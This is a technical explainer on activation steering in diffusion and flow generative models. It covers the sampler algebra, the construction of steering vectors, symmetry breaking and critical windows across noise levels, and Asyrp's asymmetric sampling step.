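# Steering the activations of diffusion and flow models, where each change carries through many denoising steps

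## How diffusion and flow models generate, and how their activations are steered

Diffusion models and flow models are neural networks that generate images, video, sound and, more recently, text. They start with random noise and remove it over a series of steps, running the same network at each step on a slightly cleaner sample. Stable Diffusion and FLUX generate images this way, and many video and music systems also use this process. Activation steering controls such a model without retraining it. While the network runs, a program adds a fixed set of numbers to the network's internal values (its activations, or hidden states) so that the output shows more or less of some feature, such as baroque style or a female voice. The method comes from language models that write one token, roughly a word or part of a word, at a time. A diffusion model instead runs its network over the whole output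 repeatedly, so a change made in one run affects all later runs.

### Removing noise, one step at a time

Training starts from a finished example such as a photograph, stored as a long list of numbers. The training program adds Gaussian noise (an independent random number for every entry), and the network learns to recover the original from the noisy copy. The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation of that noise, in the notation of *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022). The noisy list, y, is the sample state, and the network's estimate of the original, D, is the clean-sample prediction. Training minimises the squared error of D, so the best prediction is the average of the originals that could have produced y, weighted by how likely each one is. At high noise, almost any photograph could have produced y, so D is close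 to the mean of the whole training set, and it becomes sharper as σ falls.

Generation runs the other way. A sampler, the program that calls the network, draws pure noise as the first state and then works down a list of noise levels that ends at zero. Karras and colleagues start at σ = 80 for data whose own standard deviation is 0.5, so nothing of any picture is visible at first. At each level the sampler asks the network for D. The difference y − D is then the estimated noise, and dividing by σ gives the amount of noise per unit of noise level. Moving from σ down to σ_next therefore changes the state by (σ_next − σ)(y − D)/σ, which rearranges to

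next state = D + (σ_next/σ)(y − D).

At each step, the sampler takes the network's prediction D and adds back the estimated noise, scaled down to the new noise level. Suppose one entry of the state is 5, the network predicts 1 for it, and the noise level drops from 10 to 8. The estimated noise is 5 − 1 = 4, so the next value is 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. This is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the old state and 20% on the prediction. The prediction makes up only part of the new state at every step except the last, where σ_next is zero and the sampler outputs D itself.

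This is Euler's method, the simplest numerical way to follow a differential equation. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that DDIM, one of the most widely used samplers for diffusion models, is equivalent to it. Many diffusion models also rescale the state as they go to keep its overall size constant, and for them y is the state after undoing that scaling. Some samplers depart from the formula. Heun's method calls the network a second time in each step to correct the slope. Stochastic samplers add fresh noise at every step. Karras and colleagues describe this as actively correcting errors from earlier steps, but they also found that too much noise gradually removes detail.

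Flow models use the same update, although they blend the clean sample with noise instead of adding noise to it. In *DexOPD* (2026), the state is y = (1 − σ) × clean + σ × noise, with σ running from 1 to 0. The network predicts a velocity v, which stands for noise − clean, and the sampler adds (σ_next − σ)v to the state. Subtracting σv from the state leaves the clean part, so D = y − σv and v = (y − D)/σ. Substituting this v into the velocity step gives exactly the formula above. *Rethinking Diffusion Model in High Dimension* (2025) contains the same rearrangement, with weight σ_next/σ on the old state and 1 − σ_next/σ on the prediction.

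Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching*, argue that when the noise is Gaussian, the two frameworks are the same generative model with different noise schedules and different weightings of the training error. Dividing a flow state by 1 − σ gives a diffusion state with noise level σ/(1 − σ). Both descriptions give the same picture, but a step weight worked out in one can't be used directly in the other, because the ratio between successive noise levels differs. For example, a flow step from 0.5 to 0.4 has a ratio of 0.8, while the same step in diffusion units goes from 1 to about 0.67, a ratio of 0.67.

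At each step the network receives the state, the time (equivalently the noise level) and the prompt (*An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, Holderrieth and Erives, 2026). The noise level enters as a vector that rescales and shifts the hidden states throughout the network. A separate, frozen text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that stay the same at every step. The sampler takes the noise level from a preset schedule rather than measuring the noise in the state, so the two may not match once steering has pushed the state somewhere unusual.

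Most large image models run this process on a compressed version of the image. A 1024 × 1024 colour picture has about three million numbers, and an autoencoder (a pair of networks, one that compresses and one that restores) might shrink each side by a factor of sixteen. The sample state is then a small grid of compressed values, which the restoring network turns into pixels once, at the end. Stable Diffusion 3 generates an image in 50 Euler steps, according to Holderrieth and Erives.

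### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

Early diffusion models mostly used a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the image in stages while increasing the number of values that describe each location. In an example from Holderrieth and Erives, a 256 × 256 image with 3 values per pixel becomes a 32 × 32 grid with 512 values per cell. A middle block processes this small grid, and the second half expands it back to full size. Skip connections carry intermediate results from the first half directly to the second, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the middle. Editing only the middle block therefore leaves much of the information that reaches the second half unchanged. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, call the hidden states at the smallest grid size h-space. In U-Nets that take a text prompt, cross-attention layers add information from the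 prompt's vectors to the hidden state at each image location.

Newer models mostly use a diffusion transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of blocks that share the same structure. Within each block, every token can draw on every other. The stack doesn't narrow in the middle. In the simpler design, the prompt again comes in through cross-attention, and the blocks use its vectors without changing them.

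Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 give the text its own stream. Their blocks update the text tokens as well as the image tokens, and each kind attends to the other through joint attention. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) describes how FLUX.1 begins with double-stream blocks, which keep text and image separate except in attention, followed by single-stream blocks, which join all the tokens into one sequence and process them with shared weights. The models also combine a condensed summary of the prompt with the noise level and use the result to modulate every block. Steering can therefore alter the image tokens, the text tokens or the summary.

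### Building a steering vector

A steering vector is a fixed direction that a program adds to the hidden states at some layer. The most common way to find one is to compare hidden states from different runs. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the versions used for language models: Activation Addition subtracts the hidden states of one prompt from those of a contrasting prompt, Contrastive Activation Addition averages these differences over many pairs, and Representation Engineering takes the main axis of variation among the differences. Averaging has become the default, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls the difference of means a widely used estimator.

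For image models, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, give a worked case. One prompt is "A picture of a man, baroque style" and its partner is "A picture of a man". They generate an image from each and save the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. Next they average over the image patches, so that each layer and step has one vector per prompt, and subtract the plain one from the baroque one. Several pairs of prompts give a cleaner direction than a single pair, because whatever is peculiar to one man in one picture tends to average out. For n pairs, with h⁺ and h⁻ for the hidden states with and without the concept,

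v = (1/n) × the sum of (h⁺ − h⁻) over all pairs, and then h becomes h + αv.

The number α is the strength. A positive value adds the concept and a negative value suppresses it. The schedule is the rule that sets α at each step, and the simplest schedule keeps α constant.

Papers implement this formula differently. Konovalova and colleagues work in the text stream of FLUX.1 and keep a separate direction for each text-token position instead of averaging them. They used 20 prompt pairs for concrete objects and 135 for nudity, and applied the resulting vectors over 28 steps in one version of the model and 4 in a faster, distilled version. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, apply the method to music, averaging over time frames where an image model would average over patches. They use the same addition in a U-Net, a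 diffusion transformer and a flow transformer. Gaintseva and colleagues also adjust the steering strength based on the hidden state. To erase a concept such as Snoopy, they measure how far each patch's hidden state points along v and subtract in proportion, so a patch with no trace of Snoopy barely changes.

The recipe has a complication in diffusion models that doesn't arise in a single pass. If two prompts start from the same noise, their sample states are identical only at the first step. The runs then diverge, so a difference recorded at step twenty combines the prompt's effect at that step with its earlier effects on the image. Whether this makes the direction worse or better has to be tested. Konovalova and colleagues avoid the issue by computing their vectors only at the first step.

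Averaging differences in activations can also miss a constant direction that would steer well. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, studied image models that others had improved by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for, say, spelling requested words correctly. They measured how much of the improvement they could reproduce by adding a constant vector to the original model's hidden states. They ran the original and improved models on identical noisy states, which avoids the problem described above, and averaged the difference. Across six models, this average recovered 12% to 79% of the gain. Vectors of the same shape, fitted by optimisation so that the steered model's velocity matched the improved model's, recovered 90% to 96%. For one reward, a model of human preference, the averaged vector pointed in nearly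 the right direction, and its main fault was being too short. For spelling, the fitted vector kept 96% of its gain after they completely removed the averaged direction from it. These vectors come from comparing two models rather than two prompts, so the results do not show that averages over prompt pairs fail in the same way.

In early work on optimised directions, Kwon and colleagues froze the diffusion model and trained a small network, rather than averaging, to produce shifts in h-space that moved the image towards a text description such as "smiling face". The same shift had the same effect on different faces, and scaling it up or down made the smile stronger or weaker. This regularity is much of the reason people kept trying plain addition.

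### Directions from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, finds directions without anyone naming the concept beforehand. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, use a common form. An encoder multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each feature, with many more features than the hidden state has dimensions. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A decoder multiplies these scores by a second matrix, and training adjusts both matrices until the output resembles the original hidden state. Each column of the decoder matrix belongs to one feature and has the same dimension as the hidden state, so it can serve as a direction.

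To find out what the features mean after training, Tinaz and colleagues checked which objects appeared in the finished images where each feature had been active. They then added the decoder columns for the apple features to the hidden states in the bottom-right quarter of the grid and subtracted them elsewhere, and the prompt "An apple in a basket" produced an image with its apples in that quarter. They edit the original hidden state rather than replace it with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is never perfect and would introduce errors. The formula is still h + αv, with a decoder column as v. Staniszewski and colleagues sum the columns of several features that score high for a concept.

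Gaintseva and colleagues object that SAEs are unstable, need extensive training, and don't let the user choose in advance which attributes will be found. These are drawbacks when the goal is to remove one known concept. Prompt pairs, however, can only reveal concepts that someone thought to write down. An SAE is better suited to studying what a model represents at different steps, although Tinaz and colleagues had to train a separate one for every combination of layer and step they studied.

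### Guidance, and models that denoise text

Nearly all image models that follow prompts rely on classifier-free guidance (CFG). At each step the sampler runs the network twice on the same state, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and combines the two predictions as

unprompted + w × (prompted − unprompted).

With w = 1 this is the ordinary prompted prediction. Larger values exaggerate the prompt's contribution, and Holderrieth and Erives give 2 to 5 as the range for Stable Diffusion 3. Some papers start the sum from the prompted prediction, which makes their scale smaller by one. The formula is the same for velocities and clean samples, so the guided prediction replaces D in the sampling step. Models such as FLUX.1-dev are trained to imitate guidance and need only one pass per step. When a step uses two passes, a steering vector can be added in either or both, and the choice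 changes the effect of a given steering strength.

Text needs a different kind of noise, because mixing a word with Gaussian noise does not produce a word. A masked diffusion language model replaces tokens with a mask and learns to predict them from the tokens that remain. To generate text, it starts from a row of masks. Each pass predicts every masked token at once, the sampler fills in some of them, and the next pass takes the partly filled text as input. This text is the sample state. Steering works as before, and the simplest baseline in *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) adds α times a difference-of-means vector to the hidden states at each denoising step.

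### What passes from one step to the next

In all of these models, a hidden state lasts for one pass. The network computes it from the current sample state, the noise level and the prompt, and uses it to produce a prediction. The sampler then discards it, and the next pass starts over from its own three inputs. The same is true of the text stream. FLUX.1's blocks rewrite the text tokens within a pass, but the next pass starts again from the text encoder's original vectors, so a shift added to the text tokens at step ten is no longer in them at step eleven.

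The effect of a steering vector can last beyond the step at which it is added. Adding the vector to the hidden states at step ten changes that step's prediction, which the sampler mixes into the sample state. Step eleven then computes all its hidden states from the altered sample. If the schedule keeps steering on, the program adds the vector again, to hidden states that already reflect the earlier additions. Only the sample state carries the change forward, and later steps may amplify it or gradually remove it.

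## How a change at one step reaches the finished sample

Comparing two runs of the sampler from the same starting noise, one with steering and one without, shows what later steps do to a steering change. A little algebra gives an approximate rule for how the gap between the two states changes at each step. An example where each sample is a single number shows what the rule explains and where it fails.

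### The rule for one step

Write r for σ_next/σ, the weight that a step leaves on the old state. The sampling step is then

next state = r y + (1 − r) D(y).

Suppose the steered run has reached y + δy, and the steering vector shifts the network's prediction there by an amount g. The next steered state is r(y + δy) + (1 − r)[D(y + δy) + g]. For a small gap, D(y + δy) is close to D(y) + D′δy. Here D′ is the slope of D, the amount by which the clean-sample prediction moves when the state moves by one unit. Subtracting the unsteered step from the steered one leaves

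next δy = [r + (1 − r)D′] δy + (1 − r) g.

The first term is the gap left from earlier steps, multiplied by the bracket, which is a weighted average of 1 and D′. That gap grows when D′ is above 1, shrinks when D′ is below 1, and, whatever the step size, stays the same when D′ is exactly 1. The last term is the fraction 1 − r of the new push that the sampler takes.

Applying the rule repeatedly gives the gap in the finished sample. A push at step k enters the state as (1 − r_k)g_k, and the bracket of every later step then multiplies it:

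final δy = the sum over all steps k of (1 − r_k) g_k × (the product of the brackets of all steps after k).

For an image, y and D each have many thousands of entries, and D′ is a matrix that describes how each entry of the prediction responds to each entry of the state. The algebra is the same, except that the brackets are now matrices, so the order of multiplication matters. A push can shrink along one direction and grow along another.

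For a perfectly trained network, the slope D′ equals the variance of the clean samples that could have produced the state, divided by σ². If those candidates differ widely compared with the noise, a small change in the state moves a lot of weight from some candidates to others, and the prediction changes a lot. If some number is the same in all of them, D′ is zero along that direction, and each later step multiplies the gap by r. Suppose a number is 0 in every training example, the noise levels are 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and steering adds 0.6 to the number's prediction at the first step only. The gap is 0.3 after that step, then 0.15, 0.075, 0.0375 and 0 after the next four, so none of the push remains in the finished sample.

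### A worked example with two possible outputs

Now let every training example be a single number, −1 or +1, with equal odds. Given a noisy state y, the odds of +1 against −1 are exp(2y/σ²) to 1, and the average of the two candidates is

D = tanh(y/σ²), with slope D′ = (1 − D²)/σ².

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1 and passes through 0 at the midpoint. D is therefore close to 0 at high noise, and close to −1 or +1 at low noise unless y is very near the midpoint. *Score Shocks* (Sarkar, 2026) derives the same tanh for two bell-shaped clusters, which approach two exact points as the clusters narrow.

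An unsteered run with the noise levels above starts at y = −0.3. At the first step, D = tanh(−0.3/16) = −0.019 and r = 0.5, so the next state is 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.5 × (−0.019) = −0.159. Four more steps bring the sample to −1.00. The first four columns of the table show this run, and the last column shows the finished value when steering adds 0.6 to D only at that row's noise level. This moves the next state by 0.3 at any one of the first four steps, where r is 0.5, and by 0.6 at the last step, where r is 0.

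| Noise level σ | State without steering | Prediction D | Slope D′ | Finished value after one push here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.300 | −0.019 | 0.06 | +1.00 |
| 2 | −0.159 | −0.040 | 0.25 | +1.00 |
| 1 | −0.100 | −0.099 | 0.99 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.099 | −0.378 | 3.43 | +0.75 |
| 0.25 | −0.239 | −0.999 | 0.03 | −0.40 |

A push at σ = 4 moves the next state across the midpoint, from −0.159 to +0.141. Steering then stops, and the ordinary sampler takes the state to 0.088, leaves it there for one step, raises it to 0.213 and ends at +1.00. Pushes at σ = 2 and σ = 1 have the same result. In all three cases, the push determines which of the two valid outputs the sampler produces, and the unsteered steps that follow bring the state all the way to that output.

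The push at 0.5 also carries the state across the midpoint, but only to +0.061. One step remains, and at σ = 0.25 the prediction for that state is tanh(0.98) = 0.75, a value no training example has. This result partly reflects the coarse schedule, since one extra unsteered step at σ = 0.125 would bring the sample to +1.00. With a push at 0.25, the prediction has already settled at −1.00, steering adds 0.6, and the sampler outputs −0.40 because no step remains to correct it. Another unsteered step would bring the sample back to −1.00, removing the push's effect entirely. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) likewise describes the pull towards the data as weakest near pure noise and dominant near the end.

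Steering at every step gives +1.60. The states are 0.141, 0.388, 0.679 and 1.135, so the run is already heading to +1 after the first push, and the later pushes only carry it past. At low noise the steered prediction is either −1 + 0.6 or +1 + 0.6, so constant steering can end at −0.40 or +1.60, neither of which is a valid output. Steering at only the first three steps gives +1.00. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar overshoot with two Gaussian clusters, where an outside push at every step left the samples far from the data.

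### What a plain sum over steps leaves out

A simpler rule adds up the deviations from each step. Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish (2026) use such a rule in *When Geometry Aligns*, which studies what happens when some of a model's hidden states are mirror images of what they should be. They follow each step's disturbance through the network into its noise prediction and then into the sampler's next state, and add the resulting deviations over all the steps. Their formula has no term for what later steps do to an earlier deviation, which amounts to setting every later bracket to 1.

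In the two-valued example, for a single push at any of the first four levels, the plain sum adds 0.3 to an output of −1.00 and gives −0.70. The true result is +1.00 for three of those levels and +0.75 for the other. For a push at the last level, the sum gives −0.40, which is exactly right because no later step can alter the push. When every step is steered, the pushes total 1.8 and the sum gives +0.80, half the true value of +1.60.

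Faramarzi and colleagues call the argument heuristic. It is good enough for their purpose, which is to explain why a small fault may matter more in a model that runs fifty times than in one that runs once. But it is a poor guide to choosing steps, because it can rank them only by how strongly each responds at the moment of the push. In this example, the first four steps respond equally and differ only in what the sampler does afterwards.

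### Why sensitivity peaks at intermediate noise

The slope column of the table rises from 0.06 to 3.43, then falls to 0.03. The slope is the variance of the possible outputs divided by σ². At high noise both outputs are still possible, but their variance can't exceed 1 and σ² is 16, so the ratio is small. At low noise σ² is tiny, but the variance is even smaller because only one output is left. Between these extremes the ratio can exceed 1, because both outputs are still possible and the noise is small enough to distinguish them.

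The peak is easier to see in a run that stays exactly at the midpoint, where D = 0 and D′ = 1/σ². The five brackets are then 0.53, 0.625, 1, 2.5 and 16. A very small shift in D at σ = 4 changes the finished value by 12.5 times the shift's size. The multiplier is 20 at σ = 2 and σ = 1, 8 at σ = 0.5, and 1 at σ = 0.25. Delaying a push by one step removes one bracket from its product, which increases the push's effect if that bracket is below 1 and reduces it if the bracket is above 1. When all steps have the same r, a push therefore has the largest effect where D′ passes through 1, which is σ = 1 in this example.

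The change at σ = 1 is what physicists call spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which a balanced state becomes unstable and the system settles on one side. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* introduced this account in 2023, and Stančević and Ambrogioni (2025), in *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion*, work it out for two isolated data points. They look for fixed points, which are states that the prediction leaves unchanged. In the two-valued example this requires y = tanh(y/σ²). Above σ = 1 the only solution is y = 0, and the sampler pulls every state towards the middle. Below σ = 1, the solution at 0 is unstable and two stable solutions move apart, to about ±0.70 when σ = 0.9 and ±0.999 when σ = 0.5. The same equation describes a simple magnet, with σ² as the temperature. When the magnet cools past a critical point, it has to point one way or the other,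 and a slight outside field determines which, much as a steering push does near σ = 1.

Sarkar puts numbers on the growth for two bell-shaped clusters centred at −a and +a, each with standard deviation σ₀. Midway between them, small gaps start to grow once σ² + σ₀² falls below a². If a run stays at the midpoint to the end and takes very small steps, a gap that exists at that threshold grows by a factor of

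exp(½[a²/σ₀² − 1 − ln(a²/σ₀²)]).

For a = 3 and σ₀ = 1, the threshold is σ ≈ 2.8 and the factor is about 18. The factor grows without bound as the clusters shrink to points, which is why the last midpoint bracket above was as large as 16.

Most runs don't stay at the midpoint. The zone in which the prediction switches from one cluster to the other has width (σ² + σ₀²)/a, so it narrows quickly as the noise falls. In the worked example, the zone is 0.25 wide at σ = 0.5, and the unsteered state, −0.099, is well inside it. At σ = 0.25 the zone is 0.0625 wide and the state is nearly four widths from the midpoint, so small pushes no longer change the run's outcome. Sensitivity is therefore high only when the noise level is right and the state is still near a boundary.

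Amplification also requires a choice between alternatives. Suppose a feature such as overall brightness follows a single bell curve with standard deviation 1. Then D′ = 1/(1 + σ²), which is below 1 at every noise level, so no step amplifies a push. With the same five levels and the same shift of 0.6, a single push changes the finished value by 0.11, 0.19, 0.25, 0.28 or 0.60, from the earliest level to the latest. The best time to steer a gradual feature may therefore be quite different from the best time to steer a choice between a cat and a dog.

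All of these formulas assume a perfect network, but a trained one only approximates the score, (D − y)/σ², which is the direction in which the noisy data become more likely. *A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, a small error in the score doesn't remove such a split between outputs. A weak steering shift also changes the score only slightly, so it should move the split without removing it. However, the proof covers changes to the log-density, and a steering vector may not correspond to one. Sarkar checked the growth formulas numerically on artificial distributions, not on trained image models.

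The symmetry-breaking account predicts that a sampler can start at a lower noise level than usual with little loss of quality, down to a critical level, below which quality falls sharply. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) describes tests of this with networks trained on small image datasets, including handwritten digits and faces. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) reports that quality stayed largely constant down to such a level, provided that the starting noise had a suitable mean and covariance.

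### A theorem on critical windows

A critical window is a limited range of noise levels in which a generator settles some feature of its output. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proved that such windows exist for a fairly broad class of data, but the proof required every sub-population to have a smooth, single-peaked shape, and its error bound grew with the dimension of the data. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) removed both limitations with a much shorter proof.

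Their theorem is about a test that adds noise to a picture, say of a brown cat, and has an image model denoise it. The result is still a brown cat if the noise is low, and could be anything if the noise is very high. At some level in between, it may be a cat of any colour, so a state at that noise level fixes the species but not the colour.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The model's outputs are a mixture of sub-populations, such as brown cats, other cats and everything that isn't a cat. Noise is added in a chain, so that each noisier version depends only on the one before it, and in the same way for every sub-population. And the denoiser samples correctly from the clean outputs that fit the noisy state. The theorem measures differences by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Choose a small number ε.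 Suppose that at some noise level

- noisy brown cats and noisy cats in general are at most ε apart, and
- noisy cats and noisy non-cats are at least 1 − ε² apart.

Then denoising a noisy brown cat from that level gives a distribution within ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2) of the distribution of cats in general, where W is the total weight of non-cats divided by the total weight of cats. With equal weights and ε = 0.05, no event's probability is off by more than about 8.5 percentage points. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension. It also holds for masked text and for models that write one token at a time, since the proof doesn't require Gaussian noise.

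The two conditions conflict when cats and non-cats blur together before the colours of cats do, and the theorem is then uninformative. Li and colleagues show that the conditions are compatible in several standard cases. For two Gaussian clusters of unit width centred at μ and −μ, they place the window around time ln‖μ‖ of the usual noising process. This time corresponds to a noise level of √(‖μ‖² − 1), exactly the threshold at which gaps begin to grow in Sarkar's formula. The agreement is reassuring because one paper compares whole distributions and the other follows neighbouring runs.

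The theorem's window can span a tenfold range of noise levels. If the centres are 100 widths from the midpoint and ε is 0.1, the definitions give a window from a noise level of about 39 to one of about 395. The window is narrow in the sense that this range doesn't depend on the number of dimensions in the data, but a sampler may still spend many of its steps there.

The theorem also concerns adding noise and sampling again rather than steering. It identifies the noise levels at which a state doesn't yet fix the colour, so a push could still determine it. It doesn't cover how strong that push must be or how much it might damage the rest of the image.

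### Limits of the linear picture

The one-step rule assumes a small gap, and the pushes in the worked example are not small. For the push at σ = 4, the rule with the slopes from the table predicts a gap of 0.41 by σ = 0.25, close to the true gap of 0.45. At the last step, the slope at the unsteered state is only 0.03, so the rule predicts a final change of 0.013, but the output actually goes from −1.00 to +1.00. The rule fails here because the two states are now on opposite sides of the midpoint, and the model's prediction climbs by almost 2 between them. Replacing D′ with the average slope between the two runs makes the rule exact, but that average is known only after both runs have finished. The linear rule can therefore show when a run is easy to tip, but not whether a given push will tip it.

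The boundary also depends on how common each cluster is, and it shifts towards the rarer one. If only one training example in ten is +1, the prediction becomes tanh(y/σ² − 1.10), and the boundary is at y = 1.10σ², which is 17.6 at the first noise level. From the same starting point of −0.3, steering at the first three steps now leaves the output at −1.00. A steering strength that reliably produces a common feature may therefore do nothing for a rare one, even at the same steps. A prompt also changes these odds.

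One common kind of random sampler gives the old state a weight of r² instead of r and then adds fresh noise. If the steered and unsteered runs use the same random draws, subtracting one from the other cancels the noise, and the rule still holds with r² in place of r. In ordinary use, though, the fresh noise can push the state back over the boundary. Stančević and Ambrogioni likewise say that small differences between runs decide the branch in a deterministic sampler, while the added noise decides it in a random one.

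With a random sampler, a push changes the probability of each outcome but doesn't guarantee one. In the two-valued example, with a perfect network and very small steps, such a sampler ends at +1 with probability (1 + D)/2. A state 0.3 above the midpoint therefore has a 54% chance of ending at +1 when σ = 2, 65% when σ = 1 and 92% when σ = 0.5. The deterministic sampler would finish near +1 at all three values of σ. A push that determines the result with one sampler may therefore shift the results only slightly with another, and early pushes, made when σ is large, are the most likely to be lost.

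Real images have many features at once. Li and Chen study a simplified version with nested clusters, such as animals that divide into cats and dogs, which divide again by colour. They prove that the sampler settles these choices in order, starting with the most widely separated groups. Each choice therefore has its own critical noise level, and a push that comes after the species is settled can still come before the colour is. Sarkar finds that a distant third cluster adds an exponentially small correction to the two-cluster formulas, so they remain a good approximation when the choice is between two clusters and the others are far away.

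Two features that settle at similar noise levels are harder to separate because the matrix D′ links them. A push towards one also moves the prediction of the other, and later steps may amplify this side effect more than the intended effect. Stančević and Ambrogioni also warn that states in high dimensions are almost never close to the fixed points that the simple theory relies on. They therefore compute an average over the states a sampler visits, which implies that D′, averaged over all directions, is never above 1. Neighbouring runs move closer together in most directions and further apart in a few. The effect of a steering vector depends on how much of its push falls along those few directions, which cannot be calculated from a single number.

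## Where the change is made and how much of it the sampler keeps

In the calculations so far, steering shifted the clean-sample prediction by g, and an ordinary sampling step kept the fraction 1 − r of that shift. The size of g depends on which hidden states the program edits, and the fraction kept depends on the sampler. Asyrp (asymmetric reverse process), an influential method from the paper in which Kwon and colleagues introduced h-space, changes the sampler so that each step keeps all of g.

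### Asyrp

Kwon and colleagues wanted to edit real photographs. They ran the deterministic sampler backwards to find the starting noise that reproduces a photograph, then generated from that noise while steering. They argued that shifting the network's output at each step would achieve almost nothing, and their explanation splits the sampling step in two. Write n for the estimated noise per unit of noise level, (y − D)/σ. Then

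next state = D + σ_next n.

The first term is the predicted image and the second is the returned noise. Their networks output n, and the predicted image is D = y − σn. If steering raises n by Δ, the predicted image falls by σΔ and the returned noise rises by σ_next Δ. With small steps these two changes nearly cancel, and they conclude in Theorem 1 that the remainder is negligible.

Asyrp avoids the cancellation by running the network twice at each step on the same state, once with the shift and once without. The steered pass supplies the predicted image, and the unsteered pass supplies the noise that the sampler adds back.

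The shift is added at the bottleneck of the U-Net, which is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 values per cell in the models for 256 × 256 images. A small two-layer network computes the shift from the current hidden state and the step number. It is trained using CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and captions in a shared space. One term of the training loss encourages the change from the original predicted image to the steered one to point in the same direction in that space as the change from "face" to "smiling face". A second term penalises changes to the pixels. Training took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards, with 1,000 images and 40 sampling steps.

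Asyrp steers only during an editing interval at the start of the run. Kwon and colleagues set its length using LPIPS, a network-based measure of how different two images look. The LPIPS distance between the predicted image and the original photograph falls as the prediction sharpens, and at 0.33 the prediction already has nearly all the visible attributes. They multiply 0.33 by the CLIP similarity of the two descriptions to get the threshold at which steering stops, so larger edits get a lower threshold and a longer interval. The threshold is about 0.30 for a smile, which gives roughly the first 490 of 1,000 steps, and about 0.15 for a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo, which gives roughly the first 680. In their tests with smiles, too short an interval barely changed the face and too long a one degraded the image. The remaining steps use the ordinary sampler, and for faces the last 167 also add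 fresh noise, which improves fine detail.

In a user study, 80 participants compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each edit, on 40 sets of images. They preferred Asyrp overall in 95% of choices for smiling and sad faces, 77% for churches, and 63% for turning people into Pixar characters or Neanderthals. The 95% is weaker evidence because Kwon and colleagues trained the DiffusionCLIP models for smiling and sad faces themselves, as no official ones existed. The noise Asyrp adds at the end may also explain part of its lead on image quality. The study compared steering with fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the asymmetric step is needed.

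### The cancellation over a whole run

The theorem is correct for a single small step. In an ordinary step, the two changes add up to −(σ − σ_next)Δ, while an asymmetric step changes the state by −σΔ. The asymmetric change is therefore 1/(1 − r) times as large, where r = σ_next/σ. If the noise level falls from 1.00 to 0.98, the ratio is 50. The proof uses 0.001 as an example of the variance of the noise added per step, which makes the ratio about 1,000 at σ = 1.

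But a sampler that takes smaller steps also takes more of them. Suppose Δ stays constant and later steps neither amplify nor shrink what earlier steps have done. The ordinary contributions then add up to

−(σ_start − σ_end)Δ,

because each step's σ_next is the next step's σ, and the terms in between cancel. From σ = 1.00 to σ = 0.50, the ordinary sampler therefore moves the state by 0.5Δ in total, whether it takes 25 steps or 2,500. The asymmetric sampler moves it by 19Δ in 25 equal steps and by about 38Δ in 50, which is why Kwon and colleagues rescale the shift when they train with 40 steps and generate with 1,000.

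A steady shift therefore still has a considerable effect under ordinary sampling, although a weaker one than under Asyrp. Classifier-free guidance is further evidence of this. It also changes the predicted noise, and it changes the images a great deal even though ordinary samplers use the changed value in both parts of the step.

To support their claim, Kwon and colleagues added random noise to the network's output in both parts of the step, and the finished face was almost identical to the original. But random noise is a poor substitute for a steering vector. A smile vector, for example, pushes the same way at every step, along a direction in which faces vary. Noise drawn afresh at each step pushes in unrelated directions and mostly averages out. Even a fixed random pattern lies mainly along directions in which photographs don't vary, so later steps shrink it.

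The asymmetric step can also be written as

next state = r y + (1 − r)[D + g/(1 − r)].

This is an ordinary step with the shift in the prediction multiplied by 1/(1 − r). Increasing the steering strength in an ordinary sampler should therefore produce much the same edit, as long as the network's response stays roughly proportional to the strength.

In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) tried this on a model of faces. They ran the network once per step, with the shift added, and used its output in both parts of the step. After they adjusted the scale, the edits looked very similar to Asyrp's but took half as many network passes. They describe Asyrp as amplifying edits, which matches the algebra. They compared the edits by eye, but covered two kinds of direction, one found by an unsupervised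 method and one from labelled examples.

The two methods are not interchangeable. The ratio 1/(1 − r) can vary from step to step, so a single higher strength doesn't reproduce Asyrp's schedule exactly. Asyrp also enlarges the change after the network has produced it, whereas a higher strength pushes the hidden state itself further, and the network's response may stop being proportional to that push. This could matter for very strong edits, but for the edits in these papers, the second pass seems to add little that a higher strength does not.

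### How well plain addition works in h-space

Kwon and colleagues report that shifts in h-space transfer between faces, scale with strength and can be added together. A smile shift they optimised on one face worked on others, whereas a shift optimised on the network's output distorted them. Replacing each image's own shift with the average over 20 images gave nearly the same result. Negative multiples of a shift also changed the expression smoothly, although training had covered only positive ones. Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" produced a face with all three attributes.

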